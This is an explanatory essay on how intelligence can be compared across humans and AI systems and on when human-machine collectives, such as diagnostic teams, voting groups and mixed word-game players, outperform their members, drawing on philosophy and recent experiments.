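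AI systems illustrate Kelly's point better than animals do, because their abilities are so uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test, whereas many people have an ordinary memory and know little mathematics. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems can have uneven abilities like these, even if the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly as an ideal system gets more computing power.

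### Better at everything that matters

Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but "smarter than humans" can still have a meaning. If one system is better than another in every dimension that matters, it is more intelligent however the dimensions are weighted. In any language, an agent that earned 0.6 in all three environments of the earlier example would score higher than the generalist, which earned 0.5 in each. Neither agent would outscore the specialist under every weighting, because the specialist is better than both in environment A.

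Sometimes one real system scores at least as high as another in every domain. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and the same in the other three. Anyone who accepts those domains and scores should agree that GPT-5 is at least as intelligent, however much weight they give each domain.

Kelly doubts that any machine will ever beat people at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. He argues that a general-purpose machine cannot outperform specialised ones. But it only has to outperform people, who are not the best possible design for any particular task. A modern phone's camera is worse than a professional photographer's, but the phone takes better pictures than a cheap camera from 1980 and does sums faster than a calculator from that year. An AI system can also use specialised tools, so it can play chess as well as a chess program by running one.

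A single exception is enough to prevent one system from being better than another at everything. Humans are not better than squirrels at everything if remembering where acorns are buried counts, and excluding that ability because it doesn't matter to humans is not neutral. The more abilities are compared, the more likely an exception becomes. If two systems were evenly matched and their abilities were unrelated, the chance that either would be ahead in all of three abilities is 1 in 4. With ten abilities, it is 1 in 512. Real abilities tend to go together, so one system is ahead in everything more often than this, but closely matched systems will still usually have different strengths.

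If the list includes every computable environment, no agent can be better than another in all of them. Leike and Hutter prove this by showing that whenever two agents behave differently at some point, some environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does. The list therefore has to leave out such environments. Genewein and colleagues suggest doing this by including only tasks of current or future interest to people. That is sensible for comparing AI with humans, but the scale is then no longer universal.

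It is tempting to allow a few exceptions by ranking one system above another if it is better in *most* dimensions. But this can produce a circle. Suppose three systems have these marks out of three:

| | Mathematics | Memory | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| System B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| System C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose one system ranks above another if it is better at most of the abilities being compared. This rule can rank systems in a circle. If A is better than B at mathematics and memory, B is better than C at mathematics and conversation, and C is better than A at memory and conversation, then no system ranks highest. Requiring a larger majority makes circles harder to form but does not rule them out. With ten systems and ten abilities, each system could be better than the next at nine abilities, and the last could be better than the first at nine.

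### A partial ordering

A more reliable way to allow exceptions is to rank one system above another only if it scores higher overall under every reasonable set of weights. Suppose a person scores 0.5 in each of ten abilities, and a calculator scores 1 in arithmetic and zero in the rest. The calculator scores higher overall only if arithmetic gets more than half the total weight, which no reasonable set of weights would give it. The person therefore ranks as more intelligent, despite being worse at arithmetic.

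Mathematicians call the result a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. No chain of rankings can lead back to its starting point, since a system would then have to score higher than itself. A superintelligence ranks above a machine that only equals people, because its few weak spots would need an absurd amount of weight to change the result. But the ordering often leaves two systems unranked if they have similar totals and different strengths. If a person has an excellent memory and average mathematics, and a machine has the reverse, neither is more intelligent overall. A hospital should choose the person to follow a patient's treatment for a year and the machine to calculate thousands of drug doses by tomorrow.

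## What counts as a human-machine collective intelligence

A hospital could also have a doctor who knows the patient's history work with a machine that calculates the doses, and the two would form a human-machine collective. A partial ordering can rank the pair against a lone doctor or a lone machine, but only if it makes sense to treat the pair as one system. It is less obvious that a million strangers who edit the same website should be treated as one system.

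### World brains and thinking layers

In *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1938) complained that the world's experts were too scattered to influence public affairs. He proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, in constant contact with every university and research institute, whose staff would collect, compare and summarise everything people knew. It could take "the form of a network", with copies in places as far apart as Peru and Iceland so that no single disaster could destroy it. Students anywhere could study an exact microfilm copy of any book.

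In Wells's plan, machines only store and copy information, while human editors do the thinking. He adds the idea of a shared memory for the whole species. He also expected the encyclopaedia to do much more than a library does, by guiding world affairs in place of dictators.

In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay first published in 1947 (Vidal, 2021, *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*), the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave machines a larger part. The noosphere is a layer of thought around the Earth, as the biosphere is a layer of life. Teilhard believed that all the world's machines were becoming a single network, in which radio and television connected people's minds and the new electronic computers made thinking faster. He called the result a "Brain of brains".

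He saw an important weakness in this comparison, since brain cells do not think but the people who make up the noosphere do. As evidence that people also think collectively, he argued that nobody could have developed an idea like evolution or the atom alone. This shows that people depend on one another's work, but it would also be true if there were only individual thinkers who read one another's books.

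In 1993 Gregory Stock argued in the book *Metaman* that humanity and its technology already form one living thing. He compared machines with shells and teeth, which are not alive but belong to an animal's body because its cells produced them. According to Moravec's largely admiring review, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, Metaman's memory is in people's minds, libraries and data banks, and its nervous system consists of travellers, letters and electronic messages. Moravec's main worry was that if everything belongs to a single organism, a fault that nobody understands could bring down the whole of it.

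Stock argues that Metaman thinks because it senses, interprets and responds. This is a low standard, since a town with smoke alarms, an emergency switchboard and a fire engine does all three.

Such a planetary network is now usually called the "global brain". Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, sorts the history of the idea into three approaches: viewing society as an organism, as Stock does; aiming at a universal store of knowledge, like Wells's; and expecting something above the individual to evolve, as Teilhard did. Heylighen calls the global brain a metaphor, but a definition reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* sounds more literal. In that definition, the network makes decisions and discovers new ideas, although no person, organisation or computer controls it. It is hard to say what would count as a decision by the entire internet rather than many decisions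 by its users.

### Partners and tools

Two American researchers in the 1960s had the more practical aim of helping people think with computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he wanted to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other.

Licklider contrasted symbiosis with two other arrangements. In one, a person directs everything and the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers have tried to automate a job completely, and people do the parts that proved too difficult to automate. In a symbiosis, the person and the computer would define the problem and solve it together.

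In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours to find out how a computer might help. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he once took several hours to convert the results of six experiments into comparable figures, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that he was the only subject.

Licklider also thought the exchange had to be fast. A general who waited a week for a computer's answer would have lost the battle by the time it arrived. He did not expect the partnership to last forever, because he thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most things. That might take 15 years, or "10 or 500".

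In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) noted that people already think with the help of artefacts, language, methods and training. He treated a person and these aids as one system, and held that the ability to write a memo or design a building belongs to the whole system. A change to one part can therefore alter the rest. For example, he imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. It would save typing, and also change how people compose by letting them write down their thoughts in any order and rearrange them later.

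Engelbart applied the same reasoning to computers. A search for the source of a computer's intelligence leads to programs, then circuits, then transistors, but never to a part that is intelligent by itself. He concluded that intelligence depends on organisation, and thought the best word for this was "synergism", meaning that the whole achieves more than the sum of what its parts achieve separately. This is usually a stronger condition than synergy in the sense that people and AI together do better than either would alone.

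He expected groups to gain even more than individuals. In an imaginary conversation in his report, a character says that three people at linked computers seem more than three times as effective as one person at a computer, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without computers. These figures do not come from an experiment.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces a 60-year dispute to these two works, reading Licklider's computer as a colleague and Engelbart's as a tool. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a modern supporter of the tool view, wants designers to build "supertools" that automate a great deal but leave people in control. The contrast is useful, but Tong exaggerates it by calling Licklider's partners "co-equal". In Licklider's plan, people set the goals and judge the results, and the computer has "a clearly secondary status" in tasks such as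 diagnosis.

### Hybrid intelligence

Researchers now often call the combination of people and AI "hybrid intelligence". *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) quotes the established definition, which comes from a 2019 paper by Dominik Dellermann and colleagues. Under this definition, people and AI must achieve complex goals together, get better results than either could separately, and "continuously improve by learning from each other".

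A human-machine collective can fail the last two conditions. If a translator edits a program's good translations and makes them worse, the two are still a collective, but not a hybrid intelligence. The same is true of a chess player and a program that beat all their rivals but never learn from each other. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that people and machines do not complement each other automatically. Whether they do depends on how they divide the work and how far the people rely on the machines, and mixed teams often do worse than their best member.

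Hemmatian and colleagues adopt the view that any intelligent system, including a group, has to perform three functions: memory, attention and reasoning. Suppose a mountain rescue team with a fleet of drones is looking for a lost walker. The team's memory includes maps, records of past searches and what each member knows. It also includes knowing who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. Without it, the team might never ask the one volunteer who grew up in the valley about the old mine. Attention means choosing which of 10,000 drone photographs somebody should look at. Reasoning means using a dropped glove and the wind direction to work out where the walker probably went.

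People and AI tend to perform these functions differently, according to Hemmatian and colleagues:

| Function | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Limited and selective, but rich in context and unwritten knowledge | Vast and fast, but sometimes invents facts |
| Attention | Narrow and easily tired, but good at noticing something odd | Tireless, but prone to false alarms and poor with situations nobody foresaw |
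| Reasoning | Slow and biased, but better at judging its own reliability | Fast, but can be confidently wrong without any sign of it |

Comparisons of human and machine abilities go out of date. Licklider thought people would supply the hypotheses and computers would test them, but Hemmatian and colleagues list generating hypotheses among AI's possible contributions. A collective is therefore better defined by the functions it performs than by which member performs them.

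How the members of a collective communicate matters as much as who they are. AI agents can exchange information quickly and almost without loss, but a person can read only so many messages. A team of five people and five AI agents may be less evenly mixed in practice than its organisation chart suggests, because the agents can exchange messages faster than the people can follow.

### Four degrees of coupling

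A group can remember, pay attention and reason without being a single intellect. Three rival detectives on the same case do all of this, but separately. They differ from the rescue team partly in how closely the members are coupled, meaning how much each one's work depends on the others'.

The simplest coupling is between a person and a tool, as when a cook uses a phone to convert ounces into grams. The phone does not influence what the cook decides to make.

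A pooled crowd combines answers from members who may never meet. A website might average the forecasts of twenty meteorologists and five computer programs. Pooling works best when the forecasts are independent, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Hemmatian and colleagues cite evidence that when people see one another's answers, their opinions converge, the group's error grows and they become overconfident.

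In an organised group, members have different roles and act on one another's work. The captain, first officer and autopilot of an airliner form such a group. Each needs information about what the others are doing, and the crew has procedures for disagreements. The rescue team is also an organised group.

The fourth kind of coupling connects brains through computers, without speech or writing. The best-known example in humans is BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University described in 2019. It linked three people playing a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see the falling block and the gap it had to fill. The "receiver" decided whether to rotate the block but could not see the gap.

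Each sender looked at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, one for "rotate" and one for "don't rotate". Electrodes on the scalp detected which light the sender was looking at, because the brain's visual areas respond at the same rate as the flicker. A magnetic coil then stimulated the back of the receiver's head, and the receiver saw a flash if the message was "rotate". The receiver chose using the same kind of flickering lights, and the senders had one chance to correct the choice.

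Five groups of three averaged 81.25% correct, or 13 of 16 rounds, compared with about eight expected from guessing. When the researchers corrupted one sender's messages, receivers learned from experience to trust the other sender.

BrainNet was impressive, but each sender could transmit only two yes-or-no answers per round. Saying "rotate" aloud would have been much faster and more reliable. In 2020 researchers in Beijing linked pairs of mice so that activity in one animal's brain controlled how fast the other ran, transmitting about four bits per second. In people, links between one brain and a computer have advanced much further than links between brains. In 2023 a team at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with a paralysing disease at 62 words a minute.

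That is still less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, so two colleagues talking can affect each other's thinking more than any of the linked brains in these experiments could. A link that bypasses the mouth and ears is more direct, but it would have to carry far more information to merge two minds.

### The extended mind

Coupling is a matter of degree, so it does not determine when many minds become one. Philosophers have proposed two relevant tests, one for whether an object is part of a person's mind and the other for whether a group has a mind of its own.

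Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the first in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

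1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
2. Otto's notebook explains what he does in the same way that Inga's memory explains what she does.
3. What makes something a belief is the part it plays in a person's thinking and actions, not whether it is inside the skull.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of his mind is in the notebook.

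Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can find things in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the address there because he had accepted it earlier, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary. They did not mean that every book a person consults is part of that person's mind.

Critics mostly attack the second premise. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she will probably also realise that the café opposite is no longer a convenient place to meet. Otto would not get that inference from his notebook. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object more generally that something can affect a mind without being part of it. A pianist could not play a sonata without a piano, but the piano is not part of the pianist. Defenders can reply that Otto's notebook need not work exactly as Inga's memory does, because people's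 memories also vary in how well they connect things.

The first criticism may not apply to an AI assistant, which might well point out the problem with the café. But an assistant fits Clark and Chalmers's own conditions less well. It gives answers that the user has never seen, let alone accepted, and a sensible user does not trust them automatically. Hemmatian and colleagues count trusting the AI neither too much nor too little among the conditions for a successful partnership. Checking an AI's answers carefully therefore weakens the case for regarding it as part of the user's mind.

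Even if an assistant passed, the result would be one person with a larger mind. Clark and Chalmers thought that a mind could extend into other people too. A waiter who always remembers a customer's favourite meal might hold one of the customer's beliefs. The waiter and the customer would still be two people, with no shared third mind.

### Group agency

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, provides a test for that third mind. It defines a group agent as an organised group that holds aims and judgements of its own and acts on them. It is hard to establish that judgements are the group's own, because they might simply be those of most of its members. List and Pettit use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to show that a group's judgements cannot always be those of the majority.

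Suppose that a theatre sues a singer for performing elsewhere. She owes damages only if her contract was valid *and* she did what it forbade. Three judges disagree:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did she do what it forbade? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

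Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The court can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the third answer, but it will then order the singer to pay even though two of the three judges think she owes nothing. It could instead vote only on whether she should pay, but then it would have no agreed reasons to give her.

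Other methods besides majority voting have this problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no method can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every combination of individually consistent opinions, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question.

From this they argue for group agents:

1. An agent is anything that has judgements about how things are and aims for how they should be, and acts on them fairly rationally.
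2. Some organised groups, such as courts, companies and political parties, act in this way.
3. To stay consistent, such a group must sometimes hold a judgement that most of its members reject.
4. So the group's judgements and aims are its own, and it is an agent in addition to its members.

One objection is that "the court's judgement" is only shorthand for three judges following a rule. Somebody who knew their votes and the rule could predict the order without treating the court as a separate agent. List and Pettit accept that the group depends entirely on its members, but reply that people dealing with it still need to treat it as an agent. The singer cannot predict what she will have to pay by asking each judge whether she owes damages, and the court may have to follow its ruling for decades after all three have retired.

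Another objection is that the dilemma proves too little. A spreadsheet could collect the votes and deduce the third answer, but nobody would say it had judged the singer. This seems right up to a point, and it shows why the first premise also requires aims and actions. Calculating a consistent answer does not make a group an agent, but a group has a much better claim to be one if it notices conflicts between its past decisions, resolves them and changes its conduct.

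The argument holds whether or not the members are human. If Judge C were a computer program, the majority's answers would contradict one another in the same way.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Neither test shows that anything is conscious, in the sense of having experiences. Clark and Chalmers argued only that beliefs could extend beyond the skull, and allowed that experiences might depend entirely on what happens inside it. List has argued that group agents probably have no experiences. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious, because its citizens exchange information in complex ways.

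Earlier writers often did not distinguish the two ideas. Wells wanted a world intelligence "conscious of itself", which could mean only that its members knew they belonged to it. Moravec suggested that Metaman's consciousness might be the mass media, because they can quickly draw the world's attention to something. But a group can pay attention in this way without having any experience beyond that of its members. Stock was more careful. He claimed that Metaman already thinks, but said only that it might one day be conscious. Teilhard de Chardin likewise conceded that no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared on Earth.

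A collective can be highly intelligent whether or not it feels anything. It can also be a single agent without being very intelligent. For example, a village council that takes positions on local issues such as parking is a group agent but not a superintelligence.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is much like the encyclopaedia Wells proposed, with volunteers instead of his distinguished staff. It performs the three functions. Its memory includes nearly every past version of every article, programs called bots draw attention to vandalism, and editors reason with one another on discussion pages.

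Wikipedia is not normally part of a reader's mind, because most readers look up facts that they have never accepted before. The encyclopaedia is not a group agent either. A group agent would need a regular way to notice and resolve contradictions, but Wikipedia's editors settle most disputes one article at a time, so the article on a battle and the article on its general may give different death tolls for years. Yasseri and colleagues mention that even the bots have had long-running conflicts with one another.

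The community that runs Wikipedia can be a loose collection of contributors on most days and still act as a group agent when it needs to. In January 2012, the editors of the English version debated two American copyright bills, decided to oppose them and closed the site to readers for a day in protest. They were a group agent in this case because they had a common aim, reached a decision by a recognised procedure and acted on it.

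### A hospital team with a diagnostic AI

A hospital team is a group agent more of the time. It aims to treat the patient, records a diagnosis and acts on it, and normally reconsiders if a test result contradicts that diagnosis. It can also face the judges' dilemma. Suppose surgery is right only if the tumour is malignant and the patient is strong enough. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and an AI could each judge consistently, yet a majority could accept each condition while a majority rejects surgery.

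Whether the AI is a member of the team or one of its tools depends on how the team uses it. If a radiologist consults it before giving their own opinion, it is a tool. If its assessment counts separately, so that the team has to respond when it differs from theirs, it has a member's role in forming the team's judgements, though it is not responsible for them in the way a doctor is. Hemmatian and colleagues warn that teams can miss a diagnosis when they are mistaken about who is responsible for which judgement. For example, the radiologist may assume that the AI checks the edges of a scan, while the AI's designers assumed that the radiologist would.

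### One person and a thousand AI agents

A person who directs a thousand AI agents is a single mind with powerful tools if that person sets every goal and checks every result. But if each agent produces one result a day and each result takes a minute to check, checking a day's results takes nearly 17 hours. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that as the number of agents grows, checking will become a bottleneck and more errors will get through.

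The obvious solution is to have some agents check and summarise the work of others. The person then reads one page a day, and the system acts on thousands of judgements that the person has never seen. These judgements are not part of the person's extended mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense, because the person has never accepted them and could not easily find them. If the agents also keep their work consistent and pursue the goal for months, the system starts to look like a group agent, with the person as its chief executive.

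Such a group would be unusual, however, because a thousand copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, whereas a company's thousand employees can draw on different life histories. If 990 of the copies recommend a plan, that could be little better evidence for it than a recommendation from one. The person may be the only member who thinks differently, and so may contribute more by asking an awkward question than by checking another hundred results.

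## When mixed groups of people and machines outperform their members

Simple voting shows how much a group can gain when its members make different mistakes.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, one judge's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time:

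$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if judges vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more judges join. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of a group of nine is right just over 90% of the time.

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, however, voting doesn't help, and the majority is right 70% of the time. If no two of them are ever wrong about the same question, the majority is always right. Voting can also reduce accuracy to 55%, which happens if exactly two judges are wrong on every question that any of them gets wrong.

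Adding weaker members can harm a group too. If an AI that is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. The people correctly outvote the AI in 4.9% of cases, but wrongly outvote it in 8.1%.

The obvious remedy is to give more reliable members more weight. For independent voters, the best weight depends on the voter's accuracy $p$:

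$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The AI's vote then counts for 2.20 and each person's for 0.85. Two people can never outvote the AI, so the group is right 90% of the time, the same as the AI alone. Three people can outvote it if they all agree, which raises the group's accuracy to 91%. As the AI improves, it takes more people to outvote it. If it were right 99% of the time, it would take six.

But this assumes that the people are equally reliable on every question. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall may be almost certain about a few questions and guessing at the rest. If the group knows which questions those are, even one person can improve on a much better AI.

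### Doctors and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tried weighted voting on 2,133 written medical cases. Physicians had already given 40,762 answers to these cases on an online platform, each listing one or more possible diagnoses. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4, for five diagnoses per case. A diagnosis received one point for coming first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy, then added them up. The doctors and models never saw one another's answers.

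Adding a single physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The models' diagnoses were more similar to one another than to physicians' diagnoses, especially when the models were wrong.

One doctor could help here, although two people could not help the AI in the example above, partly because a diagnosis has so many possible answers. Two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must have given the same answer. But the medical dictionary the researchers used lists more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to differ. If a doctor and a model independently name the same rare disease, they are probably right.

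The physicians helped the best model least, so they might add less to the much stronger models of late 2026. Zöller and colleagues also think the improvement would probably be smaller in real clinics, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value and left out many straightforward ones.

### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

A group that is good at diagnosis might be bad at planning or negotiating. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, the pattern behind the g factor. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

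In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, explained 43% of the variation in scores in this study and 44% in a second study of 152 groups. A single factor typically explains a similar share of the variation in intelligence tests for individuals.

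The groups in the first study also played draughts against a computer. Their *c* scores correlated with their results at 0.52, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. The members' average intelligence correlated with the results at only 0.18. Groups had higher *c* scores if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes and shared the conversation more evenly. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

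Members of the same team later found a similar factor in groups that communicated only by text. It explained 41% of the variation in those groups, compared with 49% in groups that met in person, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014). In their largest analysis, which combined 22 of their own studies with 1,356 groups, the factor explained 44%.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that attempts to reproduce the *c* factor had all succeeded when Woolley or her co-authors were involved, but every independent attempt had at least partly failed. On average, *c* correlated at only 0.26 with performance on other tasks. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta concluded from their own experiments that the members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups.

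The independent teams may not have found a strong general factor because they gave their groups only three to five tasks, while most of the studies involving the original team used more. But Woolley's first study found one with only five tasks, so some of the independent studies should have found one too. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) found that two factors fitted its results better than one, though it tested only 29 groups.

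Some groups are probably better than others at a range of tasks, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from factors other than their members' intelligence. These studies also tested only groups of people, and taking equal turns may help less when one member is an AI that knows far more than the others.

### What happens on average when people work with AI

Suppose a translator scores 60 on a test when working alone and 75 with the help of a program, but the program scores 85 by itself. This is *augmentation*: people perform better with AI than the same people do without it. There is no *synergy*, because the program alone does better than the translator and program together.

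Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that used different kinds of scores, they converted each result to a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is unrelated to the g factor:

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s} \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right)$$

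The first part divides the difference between two groups' average scores by $s$, the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation in an exam is 10 marks, a difference of 5 marks gives a *g* of about 0.5. The second part, in which $N$ is the total number of participants, corrects for small experiments. With 20 participants, it reduces the result by about 4%.

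On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy overall. Most of these experiments are now of historical interest because they often used simple systems that predate the leading language models (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

The same three researchers published an update in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers on generative AI, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, with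 an average *g* of −0.35. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, these figures would mean a gain of about 5 marks and a loss of 3.5.

More than nine tenths of the results therefore can't show whether the people were improving on the AI or holding it back. Two trials with doctors illustrate why this matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians used a system that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the combined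 scores could have been due to chance.

The 2026 analysis found more augmentation and synergy when people and AI divided the work, for example by doing different sub-tasks. This makes sense, because a person who does only the parts that people do better has fewer chances to make the AI's work worse. But the analysis did not show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to split.

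Vaccaro and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and the results varied widely. The AI agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review also takes time, so few of the experiments can have tested the best models of late 2026.

The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the combinations. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher in a particular experiment by luck, so comparing the combination with the higher scorer sets the standard a little too high.

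### Who should win a disagreement?

The averages conceal a striking difference. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than both when the human alone was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from experiments with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
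| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of the two would identify the bird correctly about 95% of the time, so people who always knew which answer to trust would score about 95%. People with the AI actually scored 90%, which is close. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 88%, but people with the AI scored only 69%.

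Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the condition for synergy mathematically. Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer that the person and the AI both gave. Synergy then requires two things:

- When the decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
- When it follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

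They tested this on seven sets of medical data in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. Synergy occurred in three. In one of these, which used videos of growths in the bowel, doctors alone were right 77% of the time, the AI 73% and doctors with AI 80%. When doctors kept to their own diagnosis against the AI's, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. In a study of knee scans, doctors alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80% and doctors with AI 77%. When these doctors kept to their own diagnosis, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so they would have done better to accept the AI's.

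In all three cases of synergy, the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". Their figures suggest that doctors relied too little on the more accurate AI, because in those four cases they wrongly kept their own diagnosis at least five times as often as they wrongly abandoned it. Campagner and colleagues instead suggest that people may rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

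Doctors might learn whom to trust if they found out who had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked again at the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session with about 30 questions and no practice, and participants never learned the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which they did. The average *g* for synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers:

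| AI explains its answers | Number of results | Average *g* for synergy |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but someone who later sees the correct answer can learn which explanations to distrust. The evidence is tentative because the estimate of 0.30 is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero, and none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Feedback is also harder to get outside the laboratory. A radiologist, for example, may learn what happened to a patient only years later or not at all.

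The doctors and models in Zöller and colleagues' study may have done so well together partly because a formula combined their answers, so no doctor had to decide whom to trust, which people find difficult.

### A word game that mixed groups won

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports synergy in a game in which players look for a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, the player receives a score for how close the guess is in meaning to the hidden word. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess from the round before. In the mixed groups, a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was chosen at random to play each round. The people did not know that other players might be AI.

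The best guess in each round averaged about 88 points in mixed groups and 65 in AI-only groups. Human-only groups scored in between but caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so the main advantage of mixing was speed.

The AI players tended to get stuck on one kind of word. If the best guess so far was a musical instrument, they would try other instruments, even when the scores were poor. Only 37% of the words guessed in an AI-only game were distinct, compared with 58% in a mixed game. People were more willing to try unrelated words, and the AI players were then good at finding words close to the people's better guesses. The AI players scored much better in mixed groups than among themselves, while the people's scores barely changed.

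Some of this benefit came from variety in general. Groups that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 73, better than either model alone but well below the groups that included people.

The result is consistent with the larger analyses because people were better than the AI at this game. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a fast, inexpensive model from June 2025. A newer model that changed direction when its scores were poor would need less help from people, and might do better without them.

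### Network shape and group size

In the word game, players passed information along a chain. When everyone in a group sees everyone else's results, good ideas spread faster, but so do misleading ones. Hikers in fog could face this problem if they compared altitudes by radio to find the highest point in a region. With only one hill, they should all share their altitudes and follow whoever is highest, but with many hills, this may lead them all to the same low one.

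Hemmatian and colleagues conclude from such research that well-connected groups do best on easy problems and sparsely connected ones on hard problems. A 2008 experiment by Winter Mason and colleagues supports this. But in 2012 Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search for oil on a computerised map full of misleading peaks, and the well-connected groups did better. The effect may depend on how readily people copy one another. Letting members begin independently and adding connections gradually is a compromise that has worked in experiments.

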